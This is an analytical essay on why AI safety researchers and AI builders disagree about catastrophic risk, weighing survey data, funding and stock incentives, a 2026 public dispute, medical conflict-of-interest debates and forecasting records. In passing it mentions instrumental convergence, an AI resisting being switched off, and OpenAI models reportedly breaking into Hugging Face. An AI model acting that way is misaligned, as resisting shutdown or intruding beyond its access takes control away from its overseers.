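In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues in London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Unlike AI Impacts, the team offered no payment, so interest in the subject probably had more influence on who responded.

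Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in the headline of a popular summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the survey suggests they are not.

That goes too far, because the question asked only for each researcher's greatest worry and so can't show how many would have put extinction second. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name misinformation because it is already happening. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey apparently thought this way, since 86% of them considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human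 disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total about 10%, level with malicious use, although some people may be counted twice because one answer could go into up to three categories.

The two surveys are more consistent with each other than their publicity suggests. Roughly two in five researchers think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a disaster on the scale of extinction, but perhaps one in ten, or fewer, would name such a disaster as their main worry. People who go into safety work probably come mostly from those who would name it. They may differ from their colleagues more in how much they think a small chance of disaster matters than in how likely they think it is.

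The belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable seems to push people towards both camps. AGI roughly means AI that can match people in all areas. About half of the London respondents thought it was inevitable. They were more likely than the disbelievers to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The disbelievers worried about hype. So builders and safety workers may both come disproportionately from the people who expect AI to become very powerful, and researchers who expect it to disappoint may be scarce in both groups.

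### Employers, and distance from the technology

In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They also worried more about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none of them named damage to the environment. Either optimist selection or an incentive effect would produce the first difference. But most companies that employ AI researchers don't build frontier models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about builders.

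O'Donovan and colleagues also say that their results support the idea, from the sociology of technology, that "distance lends enchantment". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people closest to a technology, who see it go wrong every day, are less certain about it than people one step away, who use it or promote it. Applied to AI, this would be a reason to trust a hesitant engineer over a confident investor, and perhaps over a confident campaigner. The survey isn't a good test of the idea, because it didn't measure how certain people were at different distances from the technology. It shows that AI researchers disagree with one another, but each of them could still be quite sure of their own opinion.

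Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 suggest that distance from frontier AI work may sometimes have the opposite effect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found academics more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. The company researchers may have taken explosive growth more seriously because they had seen systems that outsiders hadn't, or people who believed in it may have been more willing to join the companies where it would happen. Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

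### Familiarity with the arguments

If learning makes people worry, those who know the arguments best should be the most worried. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether they are. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with several concepts from AI safety, among them instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% of the respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract says that just 21% "had heard of" it, but at least 37% must have.)

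Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of the other contrasts look larger. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

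Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with the literature than to real disagreement. Learning could indeed change people's views, since a researcher who has never considered why a machine might resist being switched off will naturally assume that the switch will work. But the figures would look the same if worried people read more about what worried them. Safety researchers also know the vocabulary from their work, so even a handful of them in the sample would create some correlation between familiarity and worry.

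The safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning ideas. A builder could use this to argue that worry comes from not knowing how AI works, but that argument would have the same gap as Field's.

Field also compared respondents by occupation. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
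|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ from everyone else far more than academics differ from industry researchers. We would expect this from the invented population, in which the small field is far from the general opinion and the large one is close to it. But Field's sample contained at most ten safety researchers, too few for a reliable average, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. The agreement in the last row is perhaps more surprising than the differences, because even the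 industry researchers leaned towards thinking that their colleagues should be concerned.

One part of the study could, in principle, distinguish learning from selection. Field gave each respondent a randomly chosen short passage and then asked for their opinions again, so a difference between the groups would have to come from the reading. Three of the passages warned about dangerous technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a few pages can convert a typical researcher, but it couldn't have detected a small effect and didn't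 test the effect of a year of reading.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024. The full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

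In 2023 researchers were much more evenly divided about speed. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 39% a faster one, and the rest the current one. If the two surveys reached similar people, many researchers have changed their minds in three years, and selection would be an unlikely explanation for such a quick change. But the questions differ, and a person can want frontier companies to slow down while still hoping for faster progress elsewhere. The result also depends heavily on who was invited.

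Whom a survey invites can strongly affect what it finds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, is a study of 272 experts, 269 of whom had spent at least two years working on risks from AI. Of those who named their employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company. This panel is a sensible choice for ranking the risks but would be a poor one for finding out whether AI researchers are worried, since nearly everyone on it already worked on AI risk.

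### Inside the safety field

Surveys of safety workers are few and small. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism, sent two questions to 117 people working on long-term risks from AI and got 44 replies. One was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was around 30%, several times the median in the AI Impacts surveys, though "drastically worse" covers more than extinction. Answers ranged from a few per cent to near certainty. Bensinger warned that people's opinions might have affected whether they replied.

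Rohin Shah's 2019 interview was one of several that AI Impacts held with relatively optimistic people, including the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave. They tended to expect gradual progress, which would give developers time to notice and fix problems. AI Impacts had picked them for their optimism, so the interviews can't show how common such optimism was.

Both sets of answers are now dated because AI systems and the field have changed so much. Some prominent safety researchers have since given estimates lower than Bensinger's median. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". In 2023, two in five ordinary AI researchers gave a figure at least as high for extinction or something comparable.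 Nanda differs from many of them in finding a 10% chance intolerable.

There is very little evidence on whether safety workers are gloomy by temperament. None of these surveys included a personality test or asked them whether they also expect the worst from pandemics or their own health. The AI Impacts survey offers a hint about AI researchers in general. Many respondents who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, which a gloomy temperament ought to make less likely. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely overall, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

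The few safety researchers in Field's survey were also the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI. This high opinion of the technology looks more like a specific belief than a general mood. Safety workers also often give specific reasons for their worry. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10%, he also observed that his company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But gloomy people can give specific reasons too, and their mood may influence which reasons they find convincing.

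### Studies that could separate selection from learning

The most direct approach would be to start surveying people before they choose a career. Researchers could ask several thousand new computer science students for their risk estimates, repeat the question every year, and track what the students read and where they went to work. Suppose that after ten years the safety workers among them average 14% and everyone else 5%. If the future safety workers had already averaged 14% as first-year students, selection would explain the whole gap. If they had started at 5% and risen to 14% before applying for a safety job, learning would be the more likely explanation. If their estimates rose only after they started work, the cause could be learning on the job or an incentive effect.

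Such a study would have to be large. In the invented population, about 80 people in 10,000 went into safety work, so a study that enrolled 1,000 students would end with about eight safety workers. It would cost less to start with people who are already close to the choice, such as applicants to safety fellowships and to internships at AI companies. Many of them would already have formed their opinions, which would make early learning hard to detect, but the study could still measure how the work itself affects their beliefs.

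A lottery would be best for that purpose. When a fellowship has more good applicants than places, it could draw lots among the borderline candidates and then survey winners and losers for several years. The two groups would start out alike, like the debaters whose sides were assigned by lot, so any later difference in their estimates would come from the fellowship. An AI company could do the same with its internships. If the two programmes shifted people's estimates in opposite directions, that would be much better evidence for the symmetry objection than any survey so far.

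A lottery would measure the combined effect of learning and incentives. One way to separate them might be to keep questioning people after they leave their jobs. An opinion encouraged by the salary might fade once the salary stops, whereas someone who has learned a good argument will still know it. But the opinion could also persist out of habit or pride, so a belief that outlasts the job would be only moderate evidence of learning.

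A few existing projects have parts of the right design. The Harvard survey questioned its audience before and after the event, but only included people who had chosen to attend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts who are questioned repeatedly. The panel can show whether experts change their minds, but its members were all experts before it began. It would be more informative if it also kept questioning members who left AI altogether, since they are the easiest to lose touch with and some may have left because they changed their minds.

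## Money, status and careers on each side

No study has yet separated the effects of incentives and learning on the opinions of people who work on AI, so the case for an incentive effect rests mostly on what they stand to gain from those opinions. An incentive effect depends on how much people would lose, in money, friends or self-respect, by changing their minds. A high salary alone doesn't create one. A surgeon's pay, for example, can't bias her about the causes of the First World War, because she would earn just as much whatever she thought about them.

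### What safety workers gain from being worried

Andrew Ng's Halloween letter in The Batch gives the fullest short account of how people might benefit from raising alarm about AI. Ng says that frightening claims are an easy way to draw attention to yourself or your company, and that they let you play the saviour by selling a safer product or promoting a law. New safety rules would also bring customers to businesses that help companies comply, and Ng saw a worrying conflict of interest of this kind in a prominent backer of SB-1047, California's proposed AI safety law.

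He has also seen people make moderate statements about the dangers of AI, get attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. After a few such steps, he says, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. This is plausible, but AI was also becoming much more capable over the same period, so someone who was simply responding to events might have made the same series of statements.

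Some of the incentives on Ng's list apply to AI builders rather than safety researchers. He accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, and a few entrepreneurs of hinting to investors that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. An independent safety researcher has no model to sell or competitors to hold back, so the relevant incentives for her are attention, praise and consistency.

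Ng is cautious about what follows from all this. He writes that the motives behind any specific person's actions are hard to guess, and that he therefore usually argues about what a policy would do and not about who supports it. He also declares his own sympathies, which are with the AI community and open-source software. (He has a financial interest too, since his company DeepLearning.AI sells courses on AI.)

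Safety workers' jobs depend on the risk being real, or at least on donors thinking so. If someone proved that advanced AI was harmless, most safety organisations would have no reason to exist, while builders could carry on as before. Safety work also relies on a few funders. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven, though many of its figures are best guesses. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied about 70% of the total in 2025, and its estimated share for 2026 is a little over half. A researcher who fell out with Coefficient Giving would have few other places to apply.

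Coefficient Giving doesn't necessarily favour the most alarmed applicants. Some people in AI safety complain that it would no longer fund many of the field's founders, a few of whom hold some of the bleakest views in the field. Applicants might do better if their worries are measured and respectable. But few people would apply for a safety grant by arguing that AI poses no risk.

Friendship may influence safety workers' views more than grants do. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that practically the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve its members' reasoning. If a safety worker's friends and housemates all expect a catastrophe, she could lose those friendships as well as her job by deciding that they are wrong. Karpf accepts that people in the AI companies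 who warn of disaster are sincere, but he doesn't think that is a reason to believe them.

### What builders gain from being reassured

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave outsiders an unusually clear view of what people earn at a frontier AI company. Employee pay cost the company $1.7 billion in the third quarter, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts at about $107,000 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that its 5,300 employees held stock worth an average of roughly $44 million each, and that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more.

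The average of $44 million doesn't show what a typical employee could take home. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains, it ignores taxes and the cost of exercising options, and Anthropic didn't disclose how it had distributed the awards among its staff. The average also includes about a billion stock units that employees hadn't yet worked there long enough to earn. These unearned units are the best measure of the incentive to stay. They were worth $85 billion at the listing price, so if employees forfeit them by leaving, resigning in protest would cost an average of about $16 million per person, plus lost salary.

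Builders can also gain prestige, and like most people they want to think their work is good. A researcher who has spent ten years on language models can enjoy the thought that they will cure diseases, but it is much harder for her to live with the thought that they might kill her children. She may find it easier to find a flaw in the argument that they are dangerous than to resign.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each have a stake worth about $19.9 billion, according to Fore, and have pledged to give away 80% of it. It would be unfair to assume that they are building AI to get rich, but people who plan to give their shares away still have a reason to want the shares to be valuable. They may even want this more than someone who hopes for a comfortable life, because a few million dollars is enough for comfort and good causes can always use more.

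### Comparing the money

There is far more money in building AI than in making it safe. The table compares grants for AI safety with the finances of Anthropic alone. Coefficient Giving's own figures, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, are somewhat lower for 2025 than the bulletin's estimate.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2024 | $168 million |
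| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2025 | $351 million |
| Expected grants from all funders in the bulletin, 2026 | about $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic's employee pay, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion |
| Money Anthropic raised by listing its shares | $81 billion |
| Anthropic employees' stock awards at the listing price | $232 billion |
| Anthropic's committed spending on infrastructure | $901 billion |

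The main charitable funders expect to give $1.8 billion to AI safety in a year, about as much as Anthropic pays its staff in three months. At Anthropic's average pay, that would cover about 1,400 people, with nothing left for computers or offices. The total leaves out government institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies, so the full budget for AI safety is larger.

Funding for safety work is growing quickly, though. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much as two years earlier. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation, and encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent. Someone who went into AI safety in 2014 probably didn't do it for the money, but that will be harder to assume about people who join in 2027, so the symmetry objection may become stronger.

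### Safety workers who own shares

Safety workers inside AI companies often own shares too, so they gain when the company grows, but their jobs depend on it taking the danger seriously. It suits both interests to believe that AI is very dangerous but the problem is solvable, and that their own employer, with a well-funded safety team, is the best place to solve it. Many seem to believe roughly this. They may be right, and someone who believed it for good reasons would naturally want to work there, but outsiders should bear in mind that the belief also serves their interests.

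Independent safety groups face a milder version of the same problem. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies it examines. Redwood Research, for example, gets money from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Its researchers may be entirely impartial, but a group like Redwood could find it much harder to raise money if the AI companies collapsed, even though its work would have helped expose their faults.

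### Whether safety careers pay enough to distort belief

Sceptics often say that safety workers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. One reply is that this kind of explanation is too easy to produce, since anyone can also say that builders' profits depend on the risk being low, or make the same argument about people who study nuclear war or climate change. An incentive alone doesn't show that a belief is false, or even that the incentive caused it. But the argument may still be correct about several of these groups.

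Another reply is that many safety workers could easily find other jobs. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 at a safety nonprofit and could earn $1.3 million at Anthropic. If worry is the only thing keeping her from building AI, she would earn a million dollars more a year by changing her mind. That would give her a financial reason to worry less, which is the opposite of what the sceptics say.

Her case is less clear than it looks, because she could join the company's safety team at similar pay and stay worried. Many people in the field aren't engineers, and a fundraiser, a policy analyst or someone who has written a book about extinction may have no comparable offer from an AI company. A nonprofit director who stopped believing that AI was dangerous would have to tell fifty employees that their work was pointless. So the sceptics' charge is weak against engineers but stronger against people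 whose skills or reputations are useful only if AI is dangerous.

Many worried people also love technology and would be delighted to be wrong. They expect safe superhuman AI to cure diseases and perhaps save their own families from dying of old age, and some notice a strong temptation to believe any argument that it would be safe to build. Wishful thinking should make these people less worried. But they may also want events to vindicate them, especially if they have been laughed at for years for warning about AI. It's hard to say which wish is stronger. Nearly everyone would rather survive than be proved right, but catastrophe seems remote and abstract, while people notice their friends' approval every day.

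Safety workers probably have weaker financial incentives than builders, but their social incentives could be just as strong. Nobody has measured how much either kind of incentive affects what they believe.

### The charge that someone is paying for the warnings

This question became a public dispute in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Some critics said AI companies warn about extinction because it helps their business. Ahmed (2026) accused AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*. Other critics said a few rich donors had paid for the alarm through a network of nonprofits, and some made both accusations.

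In a post on X calling for a Congressional investigation of Anthropic, Kevin Bass (2026) argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, isn't really independent of the company. Dario Amodei had proposed that outside organisations such as METR should assess Anthropic's risks. Bass said METR's funding depends on Anthropic stock that Dustin Moskovitz gave to his foundation, Good Ventures. He put the stock's value at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. He added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which he accused of placing alarming articles about AI in major publications. He argued that this funding makes the warnings louder when Anthropic does well, whatever the facts are.

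Part of this is fair. A field whose budget has grown sixfold will produce more reports and news stories about danger even if the danger hasn't changed, so the number of warnings is poor evidence of how great the danger is. The money does come largely from one couple, and Stan describes a similar dependence on AI companies' valuations without suggesting a conspiracy.

But an interest in Anthropic's share price doesn't clearly give anyone a reason to spread alarm. An evaluator that wanted the price to rise might be tempted to judge Anthropic's models leniently. If it frightened the public so much that governments halted AI development, it could destroy the fortune it depended on. Bass's theory is more plausible if the nonprofits want rules that Anthropic can meet and its smaller rivals can't. But some funders want measures that would hurt every frontier company. According to the bulletin, Jaan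 Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has priorities that include speed limits on AI, committees that can veto it, and off-switches.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI, made a more personal version of the charge. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) claimed that Coxon feared AI long before he joined OpenAI. He said that Coxon already belonged to a network of effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, and that they helped him publicise his resignation. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

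If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon was already worried when he arrived, so his case is weaker evidence that people become worried by seeing what happens inside an AI company. His resignation would still be some evidence of how firmly he held his beliefs, since he left two months before his shares vested, according to the reports Goertzel was disputing. Helpful friends in the media could explain why so many people heard about him, but they wouldn't explain why he gave up the money.

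### Who was behind the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) asked who was funding and promoting the accusers. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and they all spiked just after Coxon resigned.

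Johnston traced much of this activity to an overlapping network of accounts linked to the AI industry, the White House and their political allies, including Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two advocacy groups with industry ties, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

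Johnston's evidence shows that people with money at stake were promoting the backlash, but not how much of it they caused. He searched for particular attacks and concentrated on accounts that made them, so he couldn't measure what ordinary critics were saying. A sudden spike could come from a coordinated campaign or from many annoyed people reacting to the same news. He plainly sympathises with the safety side, but he also found heavy posting from critics with no known industry ties, and he grants that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public.

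The safety groups' funding would still be relevant even if the industry had paid for every critical post, because both sides could be running campaigns. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that by mid-October safety advocates were also putting money into American elections.

### Alexander's three replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responded to three theories about why AI companies talk about danger: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from smaller harms such as plagiarism, or to persuade governments to shut out smaller competitors. He called all three clearly false and gave three reasons. His reasons are strong against these theories but weaker against the accusation that donors pay nonprofits to spread alarm, which he was not addressing.

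Alexander first replies that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, more than half the respondents, mostly academics without company ties, gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something comparable, and 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. He also lists people who left AI companies, including Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo. It would be strange for a marketing campaign to convince so many people who gain nothing from it and might be expected to see through it.

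The survey is also evidence in the nonprofits' favor. Grants can't have created all the worry about AI, because most of the researchers who answered the survey don't live on safety grants either. Christiano and Kokotajlo don't support this point, since both went on to found nonprofits that warn about AI or work on making it safe, and those are the groups under suspicion. Kokotajlo also puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, whereas typical estimates in the AI Impacts surveys have been around 5 to 10%. Money or status could have widened that gap, but so could selection or Kokotajlo's years of study.

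Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about AI causing extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A reader who rejects "follow the money" as an argument against people who are worried should be equally careful about using it against LeCun. He dismissed the fear of extinction before he had that company, although he was working for Meta at the time.

The second reply is that the leaders of AI companies were worried long before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could learn to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international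 body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his worry to sell Anthropic's products. Many people in the safety nonprofits could say much the same. Yudkowsky was warning about AI when there was hardly any money in it. However, not everyone who joined after the funding grew can give this reply. If the early arrivals were already worried when they chose their careers, incentives didn't create their worry, but they did select themselves into the field because of it. Someone who has been warning about AI since 2013 also has thirteen years of statements to stay consistent with, which is the pressure that Ng describes.

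The third reply is that such a corporate plot would be very foolish. A company that tells the world its product may kill everyone invites regulation, frightens customers and gives its own staff a reason to leave. The document Anthropic filed before listing its shares fits this reply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". If Anthropic were exaggerating the danger to attract investors, we would expect to find the exaggeration there. A defender of the plot theory could answer that companies have legal reasons to be careful in such documents, and that the warnings are meant for politicians instead. But anyone who gives that answer has dropped the theory that the warnings are hype for investors, and kept only the theory that they are meant to shut out competitors.

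The third reply fails almost completely for nonprofits. A charity that depends on donors who fear AI isn't being dumb if it tells them that AI is frightening. It may be honest, but good fundraising and honest warning would look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the charity publishes reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones, even though they might disappoint donors. If it does, its warnings deserve more trust.

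### Conflicts of interest in medicine

Doctors have argued for years about whether strong beliefs can compromise judgement as money can. In medicine, a conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as a payment from a drug company, risks improperly influencing a professional's judgement about patients or research. Journals usually ask authors to declare such payments. Some people think authors should also declare intellectual commitments, such as a career spent defending a particular treatment.

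In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy (2016) opposed treating financial and other interests alike. They argued that nobody could do research without beliefs, experiences and a theoretical outlook. Calling these conflicts of interest would leave no one free of conflict and would distract from money, whose effects researchers have measured. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review Bero helped to write, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer sponsored them. Bero and Grundy wanted different remedies for financial conflicts and for other interests, because a researcher can refuse a company's money but can't avoid having a point of view.

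Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth (2018) disagreed in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They saw no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest, and few practical differences. The two are hard to separate because a scientist whose theory succeeds may gain promotion and grants as well as satisfaction. The lack of evidence about intellectual conflicts may partly reflect how hard they are to measure, since an investigator can look up who paid for a trial but has no similar record of how much its author wanted to be right.

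Some committees have already tried treating financial and intellectual conflicts of interest alike. *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt et al., 2010) described such a plan for writing guidelines on preventing blood clots. A specialist in research methods with no important conflict led each chapter. Experts who had one could contribute their knowledge but could not help decide the recommendations they had a stake in.

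If Bero and Grundy are right, an Anthropic employee's shares are a conflict of interest but a safety worker's conviction that AI is dangerous is not, so the symmetry objection is wrong to treat the two as equivalent. Safety workers' salaries and grants are still financial interests, though, and a nonprofit that depends on one donor should disclose that. Builders would benefit from the distinction too, because their faith in technology wouldn't count as a conflict either. The natural policy would be to keep people with shares from deciding whether a model is safe to release, and to make sure that those who do decide don't all have the same outlook.

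If the critics are right, someone who has publicly predicted catastrophe for twenty years has a conflict of interest even if she has never earned money from it, and so does a professor who has mocked such predictions for just as long. Under a plan like Guyatt's, both could give evidence about a new model but could not vote on its release. Qualified voters might be hard to find, since most researchers who understand frontier AI have worked for an AI company, taken a safety grant or published an opinion. People without these conflicts might know less about the subject.

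The critics' view gives the symmetry objection more support, but it doesn't make the two sides equal. Builders have convictions and reputations as well as shares, so counting intellectual conflicts of interest adds to both sides. The totals would match only if safety workers were more attached to their opinions than builders are to theirs, by enough to offset an average of $16 million in unearned stock.

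## Forecasting records of the worried and the unworried

Checking people's forecasts sometimes tells us whether their beliefs are wrong, but knowing what they gain from those beliefs doesn't. If people go into AI safety because they overrate AI, worried people should keep predicting more progress than happens, and if unworried people underrate AI, they should keep predicting too little. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use the result, but forecasts about test scores and prices can be checked within a few years.

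### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI or other threats to humanity, and 80 were superforecasters, who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The institute paid participants for accuracy and for persuading others. Some questions ran to 2100, too late to award prizes for accuracy, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

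The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, somewhat below the medians in the AI Impacts surveys. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The two groups were closer on smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters for a catastrophe of any kind that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

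Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some blamed the format. One participant, commenting under the announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation: people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other participants' forecasts of long-range risk.

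This is some of the best evidence for a bias on the worried side. However, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse. Someone whose friends are all worried could easily do it, but it is a mistake about people rather than AI.

The tournament also offers a little evidence on whether worried people are just gloomy. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats too, as we would expect if temperament were partly responsible. But they may have had reasons to think that societies are fragile, or that AI makes other weapons more dangerous. Some people may also be more willing than others to write down a very small number, whatever the subject.

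### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and AI did much better than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

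| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

So both groups underestimated AI progress, and the less worried group underestimated it more. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalls that an earlier set of forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks was also too low, as were his own expectations.

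Superforecasters' caution worked better on climate technology, where their forecasts were too optimistic but closer than the experts'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

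In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. People may tend to enter fields they expect to advance quickly. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts may come partly from the same enthusiasm that misled the climate experts, and less from a special understanding of AI.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about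 things that change slowly.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of several long-term risks. The results therefore give no grounds for dismissing the worried participants as bad forecasters, or for claiming that better forecasters share their worry. With so few questions, though, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

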